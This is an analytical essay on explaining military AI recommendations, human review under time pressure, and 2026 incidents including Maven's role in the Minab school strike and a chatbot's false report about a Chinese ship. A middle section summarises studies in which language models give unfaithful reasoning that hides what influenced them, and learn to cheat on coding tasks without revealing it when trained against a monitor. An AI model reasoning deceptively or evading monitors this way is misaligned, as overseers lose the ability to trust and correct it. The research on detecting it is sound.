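An explanation accompanies a recommendation and describes its sources, reasons, confidence or alternatives. It could help an officer recognise bad advice or discover that a better plan was never shown, but it can also make bad advice more convincing.

### Six kinds of explanation

Suppose the planning software recommends the coast road to the relief column. The commander could receive any of these explanations with it:

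| Kind | Sample sentence | What the commander can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and their age | "The report on the coastal artillery is 31 hours old and comes from a single drone." | Send another drone |
| Calibrated confidence | "The column has a 70 per cent chance of reaching the town within two days." | Decide how much to hold in reserve |
| Weightiest factors | "Travel time counted most in favour of this road, and enemy artillery counted most against it." | Check the estimates that matter most |
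| Why this option and not that one | "The coast road scores higher than the hill road because the two days it saves outweigh the extra danger." | Disagree with the trade-off |
| What would change the recommendation | "If expected losses on the coast rose by more than a tenth, the hill road would score higher." | Watch for that change |
| The higher-level choice behind the list | "The first stage dropped the lake crossing because the map shows the water as too shallow for ferries." | Have someone measure the lake |

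The age of a source is the easiest of these to act on, because an officer can see that a report is stale without knowing how the software works. The number of sources is less reliable, because four reports may all repeat one drone's picture. A list of what the software used will also not include the scout's message that it ignored.

Confidence figures are calibrated if plans succeed about as often as the software predicts, so that about 70 per cent of the plans it gives a 70 per cent chance succeed. Software that gave every plan a 70 per cent chance could meet this standard and still be useless for choosing between them. Armies also learn the results only of plans they carry out, so nobody can check the figures for the plans they rejected.

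A program can estimate which inputs matter most by removing one at a time and measuring how much the score changes. This method fails when inputs overlap. If two reports describe the same guns, removing either one changes nothing, so both look unimportant even though the recommendation depends on them.

The sentence about what would change the recommendation is often the most informative, because it shows how close the decision was. In the earlier scoring example, the coast road scored 5 points, after a loss of 4 points to artillery, and the hill road scored 4.58. If the estimated loss rose above 4.42, the hill road would score higher, so an error of about a tenth in that one estimate could send the column down the wrong road. Changing the discount factor could also reverse the result, so an explanation that mentions only the roads and artillery is incomplete.

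According to an ICRC report, the uncertainties of decision-support systems lie in the tool, its user and the interaction between them. All six explanations concern only the tool, so they would not show, for example, that a staff had approved the last forty recommendations without reading them.

### Explaining a choice made in stages

Layered systems make some explanations harder to produce. Software at the last stage can compare the plans it received, but it has no information about a concept that an earlier stage dropped.

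Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, describe a simple way to attach a chance of success to each stage. Their program steers a spaceship across a grid of 100 squares. It has three subtasks: to leave a corner full of black holes, collect a shield and enter a wormhole that leads home. The program learned each subtask by trial and error while the researchers kept two counts for every possible move from every square:

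- T is the number of times the program made the move.
- S is the number of those moves that belonged to an attempt that completed the subtask.

The estimated chance of success is S ÷ T. If the program moved down from a square 40 times, and 24 of those moves were part of successful attempts, the estimate is 60 per cent. A template then turns the figures into sentences. When a user asks why the spaceship went down instead of left, the answer is that going left would have given it a 25 per cent chance of escaping the black holes, compared with 60 per cent for going down.

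That 60 per cent describes the program while it was still learning. The next square down has black holes on both sides, and a program that often tries random moves as it learns will sometimes fall into one. A fully trained program would keep going down and escape every time. A military system that reported such a figure would be presenting the success rate of a partly trained program as the trained program's chance of success.

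The figure for the whole mission has a different problem. Muñoz and colleagues calculated it by averaging the figures for the three subtasks, but an average is not the chance of completing all of them. Suppose a second relief column can take a forest road or a valley road, and the staff simulates 1,000 journeys on each:

| | Forest road | Valley road |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the river | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
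| Then crossed it | 640 of 800 (80%) | 500 of 500 (100%) |
| Then entered the town | 512 of 640 (80%) | 475 of 500 (95%) |
| Average of the three stages | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| Completed the whole journey | 51.2% | 47.5% |

Multiplying the success rates of the stages gives the correct chance of completing each route, which is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 for the forest road and 0.5 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.475 for the valley road. The valley road has the higher average, even though half the journeys on it fail at the first stage. Multiplication works only if each percentage is based on journeys that completed the earlier stages. A crossing rate from exercises with fresh drivers and full fuel tanks would be too high for a column that has just fought its way to the river.

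The method also doesn't explain the choice and order of subtasks, which is the explanation a layered system needs most. Muñoz and colleagues chose the three subtasks and their order, so the program can explain why it goes down instead of left, but not why it collects the shield before heading home. Planning software could likewise compare ten departure times on the coast road in detail without mentioning the lake. To explain why the lake was dropped, the system has to record the score and the data behind it at the first cut, and each level has to pass that record down along with the goal.

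Such records could soon become too long to read. Muñoz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a robot on a treasure hunt, in which people preferred explanations with different levels of detail. A commander could see one sentence about the lake and open the full record only if the reason looked doubtful.

### An Israeli experiment with a replica targeting system

The most direct military evidence on explanations comes from Israel. In *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler ask whether officers would defer to intelligence from AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because they worry about AI's limits and about who would answer for its mistakes.

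*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. For the experiments, the researchers reconstructed the interface and functions of a real targeting system. Participants assessed possible strikes using intelligence from either the system or human officers.

Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers, especially when the strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). The researchers call this algorithmic aversion and found no evidence of automation bias. Adding explanatory features to the interface reduced the aversion and, according to the researchers, made people evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay on the work, Shereshevsky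 (2026) goes further, writing that more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and machine advice, but he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier reprinted the abstract in *AI for Military Support* (2026). According to a reader's comment below it, the explanatory data were three pieces of source information for each strike, provided in the second experiment. If only that experiment included them, the effect of the explanations was estimated by comparing two experiments that may also have differed in other ways. The comment also lists a desire for revenge, conservative politics and being male among the factors associated with higher approval. An explanation of the software's reasoning would not remove those influences.

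The reported results measure how readily people approved strikes, and more approval can mean better or worse decisions. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. The table shows a staff without explanations and two possible effects of adding them:

| | Right recommendations approved | Wrong recommendations approved | Total approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
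| No explanation | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60 | 56 |
| The staff becomes more trusting | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 | 68 |
| The staff becomes better at spotting mistakes | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 | 92 |

Both explanations raise approval from 60 to 80. The more trusting staff makes more correct decisions than before because most of the recommendations are right, but it also approves four more wrong strikes. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to attack the wrong target than to miss a real one.

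Whether the participants showed algorithm aversion or automation bias also depends on the missing accuracy figures. Preferring human officers to software counts as algorithm aversion only if the software's advice deserved at least as much trust. If the participants had good reason to think that officers made fewer mistakes, their preference was sensible. A preference for people also doesn't rule out automation bias. Suppose only 60 per cent of the proposed targets from either source are valid, and a staff approves 90 per cent of those from officers and 80 per cent of those from software. The staff trusts the software less than the officers but still too much, because it approves more of the software's targets than are valid.

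Small changes in the approval rate matter more when software proposes many targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. At 50 a day, raising approval from 60 to 80 per cent would add ten strikes a day. He and Yuval Shany argue that the law permits but does not require attacks on lawful targets, and that forces often hold back for moral or practical reasons. An explanation that persuades staff to approve every lawful target could therefore increase destruction even if each recommendation is correct.

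The experiment is still good evidence against the assumption that soldiers simply obey a machine. In another comment under Schneier's post, a reader asks whether participants were more careful because researchers were watching them. The reader quotes a passage from the paper about reports that Lavender's operators came to trust it so much that many approved targets in as little as 20 seconds. The experiment's findings and those reports could both be accurate if operators check less as they get used to a system.

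### When explanations help people catch mistakes

Experiments with known answers can show whether an explanation improves judgement or only raises acceptance. Most of them come from outside the armed forces.

Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people an AI assistant that was about as accurate as they were. The participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. They did better with the assistant than without it, but explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the assistant's answer whether it was right or wrong.

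Professional knowledge does not necessarily prevent this. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. They then saw predictions from an ordinary AI model and from a deliberately biased one, some with heat maps that marked the parts of the X-ray behind the prediction.

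| AI model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up 2.9 percentage points | Up 4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | Down 11.3 percentage points | Down 9.1 percentage points |

The heat maps should have helped the clinicians notice the bias, but the difference of about two points could easily be due to chance. A military explanation that marks parts of a drone picture may fail in the same way, since an officer who already accepts that the picture shows a tank may see the marking as confirmation.

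Explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze. Software proposed an exit, which was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the software also highlighted its route, because checking the route was much quicker than solving the maze. Explanations that took more effort to read helped less, and people checked more carefully when they could earn more money by being right.

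By this standard, a dated photograph of the bridge is a better explanation than a chart of weighted factors, because an officer can see from the photograph whether the bridge is standing. Even a chart that describes the software's scoring exactly may not let the officer check this. However, photographs can't confirm some of the most important claims in a plan, such as a prediction that the enemy will defend the coast tomorrow.

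A designer can also change when people see a recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI. Some saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion or click to request it. These obstacles reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did. They most helped people who enjoy demanding mental work, so a headquarters cannot assume they will protect everyone equally.

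People gave the worst ratings to the designs that were best at preventing mistakes. An army that buys the software its officers prefer may therefore get the version that makes them least careful. Perceived fairness, which *Who Made That Decision and Why?* examines for human and AI decisions, is also separate from accuracy.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have found little evidence that explanations generally improve decisions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer, Nitsche and colleagues, 2022) found that people given AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone, but no better than people given the advice without explanations. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments and found that, on average,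 people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

These averages include both helpful and useless explanations, so they do not contradict the maze experiments. But they put the burden of proof on the supplier. A headquarters should ask for evidence that officers catch more planted mistakes with a particular explanation than without it.

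### When a language model gives its own reasons

A program that scores routes by a formula can print the numbers it used. A language model produces its recommendation through billions of calculations that nobody can read, and it generates its written reasons the same way. Those reasons may argue well for the recommendation without describing what led to it. Researchers call the reasons faithful when they do describe what led to the recommendation.

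Turpin, Michael, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They gave two models several worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models picked A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. Biasing the models this way, or by having the user suggest an answer, lowered accuracy by as much as 36 per cent.

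Newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer have the same weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic used this procedure:

1. They asked a model a question and recorded the answer.
2. They asked again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer.
3. If the model changed its answer to match the hint, they concluded that the hint had influenced it.
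4. They checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time. The figure for DeepSeek R1 was 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail is not evidence that a rationale is faithful. Both models date from early 2025, and later models may behave differently.

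An officer cannot find such an omission by reading more carefully. In the earlier example of an ultimatum before ceasefire talks, the software's rationale might discuss only the enemy's supply depots even though the date of the talks influenced its recommendation. Running the question again without the date would reveal that influence, but somebody would have to suspect the date first.

A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner, Elson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of reasoning from text that only justifies an answer. The researchers found it much more difficult to get a model to hide what it was doing when the task was hard enough that the model had to work through it in writing. A timetable for 60 trucks and three fuel stops is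 probably such a task, and an officer can check the arithmetic line by line. The model may need no written steps to produce a one-sentence recommendation to issue an ultimatum. Its rationale is likely to be least reliable for broad judgements like this at the top of a layered system.

Officers can still check the facts in a rationale that does not reflect how the system reached its recommendation. If the rationale cites a report from Tuesday that a bridge is intact, an officer can open the report. This protects the staff from invented sources, but it does not show what determined the recommendation.

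### Readable reasoning or better testing

Some researchers want developers to keep the reasoning a model writes out readable, even though it is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) argues that this reasoning offers a rare chance to notice harmful intentions before a system acts on them, and that developers could easily lose that chance by changing how they train models. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for both points. A second program that read a model's reasoning caught more cheating on coding tasks than one that saw only the model's actions. When the researchers trained the model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

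Readable reasoning is useful to a military buyer mainly because it can reveal mistakes. If the text shows that the software confused two bridges, the staff can reject the plan. The staff learns much less from reasoning that looks sensible. The buyer should also forbid the supplier from training the model to produce reassuring reasons, because that could hide a fault without removing it.

Others give more weight to testing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) points out that doctors have long prescribed drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Patients need good evidence that a treatment is safe and effective, and he argues that people should judge medical AI the same way.

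Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, applies a similar argument to armed forces. He thinks explanations are worth having, but that they mostly help the engineers who design and repair a system and are much less useful to the people who use it in the field. Explanations may also lead users to think the system is unlikely to make mistakes. Wood considers good teamwork between people and machines more important.

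According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, the more creative a machine's strategy is, the less people may be able to understand it, so commanders could end up carrying out brilliant plans they do not understand. If the article is right, a commander who accepts only plans that the staff can follow will miss some of the best ones. But a plan based on a mistake can be just as hard to follow, and the commander cannot tell from the explanation alone whether a plan is brilliant or mistaken.

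The medical comparison works best for decisions that people make often. An army can test predictions of travel time on thousands of journeys and learn how far to trust them. It can't test predictions about campaigns this way, because it fights too few of them and an enemy who discovers what the software predicts will do something else. Drug trials have neither problem. Testing therefore gives the strongest evidence at the tactical level and the weakest at the strategic level, where a language model's explanations of its own recommendations are also least reliable.

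Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, offers a way to judge explanation and testing by the same standard. He evaluates the whole arrangement of people, data, models, screens and institutions by three kinds of fit:

- Representational fit is good if the system makes the battlefield easier to understand.
- Inferential fit is good if it supports sound reasoning under uncertainty.
- Adaptive fit is good if feedback and learning improve its users' decisions.

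By these measures, an explanation is worth displaying if it helps the staff understand the situation better or make better decisions. Even a perfectly accurate account of the software may do neither, and a useful explanation may include little about how the software works, as with the photograph of the bridge.

### What to require at each level of command

The levels need different explanations because their officers can check different things.

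At the strategic level, officers should receive the source and date of every important fact, the assumptions that would change the recommendation if they proved false, and the main alternatives, including waiting and negotiating. They should also see the results of several runs, including some that omit facts the staff suspects have too much influence. Since the same model can give different answers to the same question, a rationale for one answer is incomplete without the other answers. Developers should include a percentage chance of success only if they can show a record of similar forecasts, which will seldom exist for decisions about war. It would be safest to treat the written rationale like a memo from an unknown author, whose argument may be useful but whose facts need checking.

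An operational headquarters can require more from the software because parts of a campaign can be simulated. For each surviving plan, the software should show the chance of completing each stage if the earlier stages succeed, and the product of those chances. For each concept it dropped, it should show the score, the main reason in one sentence, and the source of that reason. The staff should still list their own concepts first, because even a good explanation may draw attention away from an option the software never considered.

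A brigade commander has less time to read and needs perhaps four lines: the age of the oldest report the plan depends on, a confidence figure the army has tested in exercises, the one change most likely to reverse the recommendation, and the reason for each limit set by a higher level. The last line might be "Headquarters ruled out the lake because a map from March shows it as one metre deep."

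## Reviewing recommendations under time pressure

Even four lines of explanation take time to check, and a headquarters has a limited number of officers to check them. Suppose its software produces 60 recommendations an hour and each takes 6 minutes to check. That is 360 minutes of work every hour, so six reviewers must work without a break. Two reviewers have only 120 minutes between them, or 2 minutes for each recommendation.

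### What two reviewers can do

The same calculation works for any headquarters:

reviewers needed = recommendations per hour × minutes per check ÷ 60

Six reviewers is a minimum, because people need rest and recommendations arrive in bursts. If 75 arrive in one hour, six reviewers finish 60 and carry 15 over. If 60 more arrive every hour after that, they never clear the backlog. Eight reviewers who each spend 45 minutes of every hour on checks can also finish 60, and they can handle a burst of 75 by giving up their breaks.

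Suppose a headquarters has 60 recommendations to review and its two reviewers don't have time to check them all fully. They can spend 2 minutes on each, or check 20 fully and let the other 40 through unread. If 6 of the 60 are wrong and a full check catches 90 per cent of mistakes, fully checking 20 chosen at random will catch 1.8 mistakes on average. Sixty short checks will do better only if a short check catches more than 30 per cent of mistakes. It may do that if one dated photograph settles the matter, but probably not if the reviewer has to compare four reports.

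There are four ways to close the gap, and each gives something up.

| Remedy | Example with two reviewers | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer recommendations | The software sends 20 an hour, with 6 minutes for each | Good options among the 40 it holds back |
| More reviewers | The headquarters adds at least four | Officers from other work, and experience if the newcomers have little training |
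| Cheaper checks | A better display cuts a full check to 2 minutes | Mistakes that the shorter check does not cover |
| Sorting by consequence | The ten gravest get 6 minutes each, and the other 50 get 72 seconds | Care over cases that only look minor |

In a layered system, checking often takes the least time overall when an upper level does it once for everybody below. If all 60 recommendations depend on the same map of enemy artillery, one officer can spend 20 minutes checking the map. Sixty separate 2-minute checks would take 120 minutes, and each reviewer would probably assume the map was correct.

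The software that sorts recommendations relies on the same records that the review is supposed to test, so it can miss errors in them. If a database lists a school as a barracks, the software will classify an attack on the school as routine.

### Who makes the time short

The right remedy also depends on where the deadline comes from. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish inherent from induced scarcity of time. Scarcity is inherent when the situation imposes it, as with a nuclear missile that usually lands less than 30 minutes after launch. It is induced when an organisation creates it, for example by expecting officers to approve targets as fast as software proposes them.

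Inherent scarcity of time can be distinguished from induced scarcity by asking what would happen if the reviewer took twice as long. The scarcity is inherent if enemy guns would destroy ten more trucks of the relief column, and induced if the staff would miss a daily quota. Many cases involve both. For example, an enemy commander may be about to leave a building while the headquarters has only one reviewer on duty because it expected software to do the work.

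Faster software does not necessarily relieve inherent scarcity. Supporters of AI in nuclear early warning hope that quicker detection will leave leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that somebody must verify an alarm before acting on it, which may use up the time saved. If the software detects a launch 4 minutes earlier but its alarm takes 5 extra minutes to verify, the leaders lose a minute. They give three reasons why verification takes long:

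- A good average record does not reveal whether this particular alarm is right.
- Machine-learning systems sometimes make mistakes that no human observer would make.
- People cannot easily see how the system reached its conclusion.

The argument is sound, but Amoroso and colleagues do not measure any of these times. Older warning systems also needed verification. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls that in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a computer's report of an American launch to be false and did not alert his superiors. The minutes saved should therefore be compared only with the additional checking time that AI requires, which could be small for a well-understood system.

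When an organisation's own demands create the shortage of time, it can change them, though the reviewers may not be able to ask for that. Amoroso and colleagues note that an officer who wrongly overrides a recommendation can expect personal blame, while one who wrongly accepts it can blame the machine. If superiors also reward a high number of approvals, all of these incentives favour accepting the recommendation.

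Amoroso and colleagues also draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that people tend to build a story from the information in front of them and ignore what is missing. A reviewer can see the list of targets on the screen but has to work to assemble the case against each target, and a deadline removes the time to do that.

### Experiments with deadlines

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) varied time on its own, unlike the nine-country aircraft experiment. Participants searched X-rays of luggage for dangerous objects, with either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Some worked alone and others had an automated aid of high or low reliability. The aid gave its advice before people inspected the image in one experiment and afterwards in the other.

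In the experiment where the aid gave its advice before people inspected the X-ray, having less time reduced performance with and without the aid. In the experiment where the advice came after people's own inspection, having less time hurt only those who worked alone. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. The results support asking officers for a first judgement before showing them the machine's, even when time is short. But a first judgement on a campaign plan takes much longer than one on an X-ray, which needs only a glance.

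*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports that people disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often when they had more time for each case. It treats the AI's prediction as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. In a second experiment, the researchers gave people more time for cases in which the AI had low confidence. Together with an explanation, this improved results when the AI was unsure and wrong. Allocating time this way offers no protection when the AI is confident and wrong, because those cases get the least time.

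The Wharton study, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* by Shaw and Nave (2026), suggests that people also defer to AI when they have no deadline. Its three experiments had 1,372 participants, who solved puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. A typical puzzle of this kind says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The experiments worked as follows:

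1. Some participants worked alone, and others could consult an AI assistant if they wished.
2. Hidden instructions made the assistant's answer right on some puzzles and wrong on others.
3. The second experiment added time pressure, and the third added payment for right answers and feedback after each one.

People consulted the assistant on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Under time pressure, correct advice offset some of the harm from the deadline, while wrong advice lowered accuracy with or without a deadline. Payment and feedback improved performance but did not remove the pattern.

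On those figures, the assistant would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. This helps explain why an organisation may be satisfied with such a tool even though staff accept most of the tool's mistakes. Shaw and Nave call this habit "cognitive surrender". Defense One (2026) describes the study as showing that users follow the AI even when they know it is wrong. A simpler reading is that people do not notice the mistakes, which fits the finding that using the assistant made them more confident even after errors.

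The effect of a deadline also depends on the kind of AI assistance. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca, Gajos and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles and found that time pressure changed which kinds of assistance worked best. People who over-relied on the AI also used the assistance differently from those who did not. A display may therefore perform badly in battle even if it did well in a trial without time pressure.

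None of these experiments involved a command staff or a risk to life. They suggest that short deadlines lower the quality of decisions, but they do not show that deadlines always increase deference. The Israeli experiment by Shereshevsky and his co-authors, which found no automation bias, did not compare deadlines.

### Maven's 20 people

The best-known claim about saved labour is that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System with about 20 people, could match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had employed more than 2,000. Probasco (2024) reported this in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

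The comparison is between a unit's results in exercises and a wartime organisation. It counts the people in the targeting cell but not the engineers who maintain the software or the analysts elsewhere who keep its databases current. It also does not show that the smaller cell would catch as many mistakes, since there are fewer people to notice them.

Probasco also described the corps's aim of making 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. If each check took six minutes, the same 20 people could make only 200 decisions an hour, and making 1,000 would take 100 people. Reviewing recommendations can take as much labour as before, even when software greatly reduces the labour of producing them.

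### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's use of AI in Gaza is the example of induced scarcity that critics cite most often. Amoroso and colleagues quote a claim, which they attribute to undisclosed sources, that automation raised the Israeli targeting division's output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. But Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, had given the same figures publicly in a 2023 interview, so the increase is better documented than what happened to the targets afterwards.

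Claims about how staff reviewed recommendations come from anonymous sources who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli outlets. One compared the work with Gospel to a factory, saying that staff had no time to examine a target in depth and that superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. Another reported spending about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked before authorising a bombing. The sources also said Lavender was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases, sometimes marking people with little or no connection to an armed group.

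The Israeli military disputes this account. In an April 2024 statement to *The Guardian*, it denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to examine each target independently. It did not say how long those examinations took, and the logs that could resolve the dispute are not public. The 20-second figure comes from one person describing their own practice, so it cannot be treated as an average for the whole force.

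If the account is accurate, the review was both too short and too narrow. The source said the 20 seconds were for making sure the target was male. A man with no connection to an armed group would pass that check even if it took 20 minutes. A longer review would have helped only if somebody had also asked for evidence that the man was a fighter.

Shereshevsky writes that only further research could establish how much the systems changed the outcome. He says that where hostility is intense, a force without them might still attack as many targets as its staff could find.

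### Maven in the war with Iran

Maven's largest known use was in the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical commentary, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. In March the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, a status meant to secure its funding.

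Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* cites several sources who say that tools such as Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* confirms through two sources that the military used Claude, but adds that the Pentagon has not said exactly how. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

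An article in War on the Rocks divides the first day by the number of strikes and gets roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. The division is correct, but the result is the average interval between strikes, not the time anyone spent on a target. Twenty reviewers working in parallel would have had almost 29 minutes for each target, and the military had selected many of the fixed targets long before the war.

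The labour required depends mainly on how much checking each target needs. Checking 1,000 targets for six minutes each takes 100 person-hours, which a small team could manage in a day. If each target needed three hours, finishing in a day would require 125 people working for the full 24 hours.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not released the report of its investigation. Officials who took part described it to Bloomberg, whose account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Many other outlets repeat that account, so they don't independently confirm it.

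The officials describe a series of smaller mistakes. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound. An intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that the analyst's tool had no link to the targeting database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry.

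The time for preparation then shrank when the administration ordered an overwhelming assault in the last days of February. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays that Maven took minutes to do work on target lists that had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts. Some personnel expected the software to point out old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the risk to civilians, and none of their members reviewed the site.

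A rival account blames people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who say the compound probably came from a list that analysts had built over decades. They say human reviewers would normally have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They think software might have caught the mistake, because it can compare satellite images or search public information at scale.

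These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Some people could have created the error, and others could have missed it because they expected the software to find it. The table groups the main claims by how well they are supported.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | Weapons analysts identified Tomahawk fragments; officials describe the same finding |
| The database wrongly listed the site as military | Officials in the investigation, and Albergotti's sources give a similar account |
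| Staff relied on Maven to flag old data | Officials in the investigation; Palantir denies any fault in its software |
| Maven itself proposed the school | Accounts differ |
| Somebody checked the intelligence before the strike | Unclear; The Decoder reports that one form of checking was optional |

On the fourth claim, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says that Bloomberg reported a recommendation by Maven. A Slovenian article on the same investigation, *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, says that the site went into Maven with many other possible targets and that Bloomberg does not conclude the AI chose it. The second version fits the history of the database better. Even so, if the software kept the school on a shortened list, it would have contributed to the error without being its origin.

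The imagery's reported age also does not fully explain why the school was missing from it. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used a seven-year-old satellite picture that did not show the school. That would date the picture to early 2019, but a commercial image from 2018 already showed bright walls and a football pitch. Either the picture was older than reported or it did not show these features clearly.

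Time pressure was probably a contributing cause, and most of it appears to have been self-imposed. Striking many targets at once has a military purpose, because an enemy with warning can move weapons or fire them. But the school building could not move, so the staff could have left it off the first day's list until someone had checked it. The check would have taken little effort, since the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. At 2 minutes each, online searches for 1,000 sites would take about 33 person-hours. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone was assigned to do these searches.

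Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. One person familiar with the matter said the functions have already found some anomalies, but the number they missed would be more informative. *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's later reporting from 72news.ru, mentions dozens of changes to the software and new public data on where civilians are. It adds that some officials privately think the chance of a similar mistake is still high. The new functions could reduce that risk, but they also give staff more reason to expect the software to do the checking.

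More recent statements have not settled what role Maven played. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. In November, O'Connor reported that former officials believed the systems had largely worked as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In Minab the staff started with an old human error. In an incident from the spring of 2026, a chatbot produced the false intelligence itself. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described it for CNN on 18 September, drawing on four unnamed sources. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives the sequence:

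1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot details of the ship's cargo list, along with classified signals intelligence and public information.
2. The chatbot identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, which circulated across the military.
4. Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board.
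5. Officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's part in it and found that the identification was wrong.

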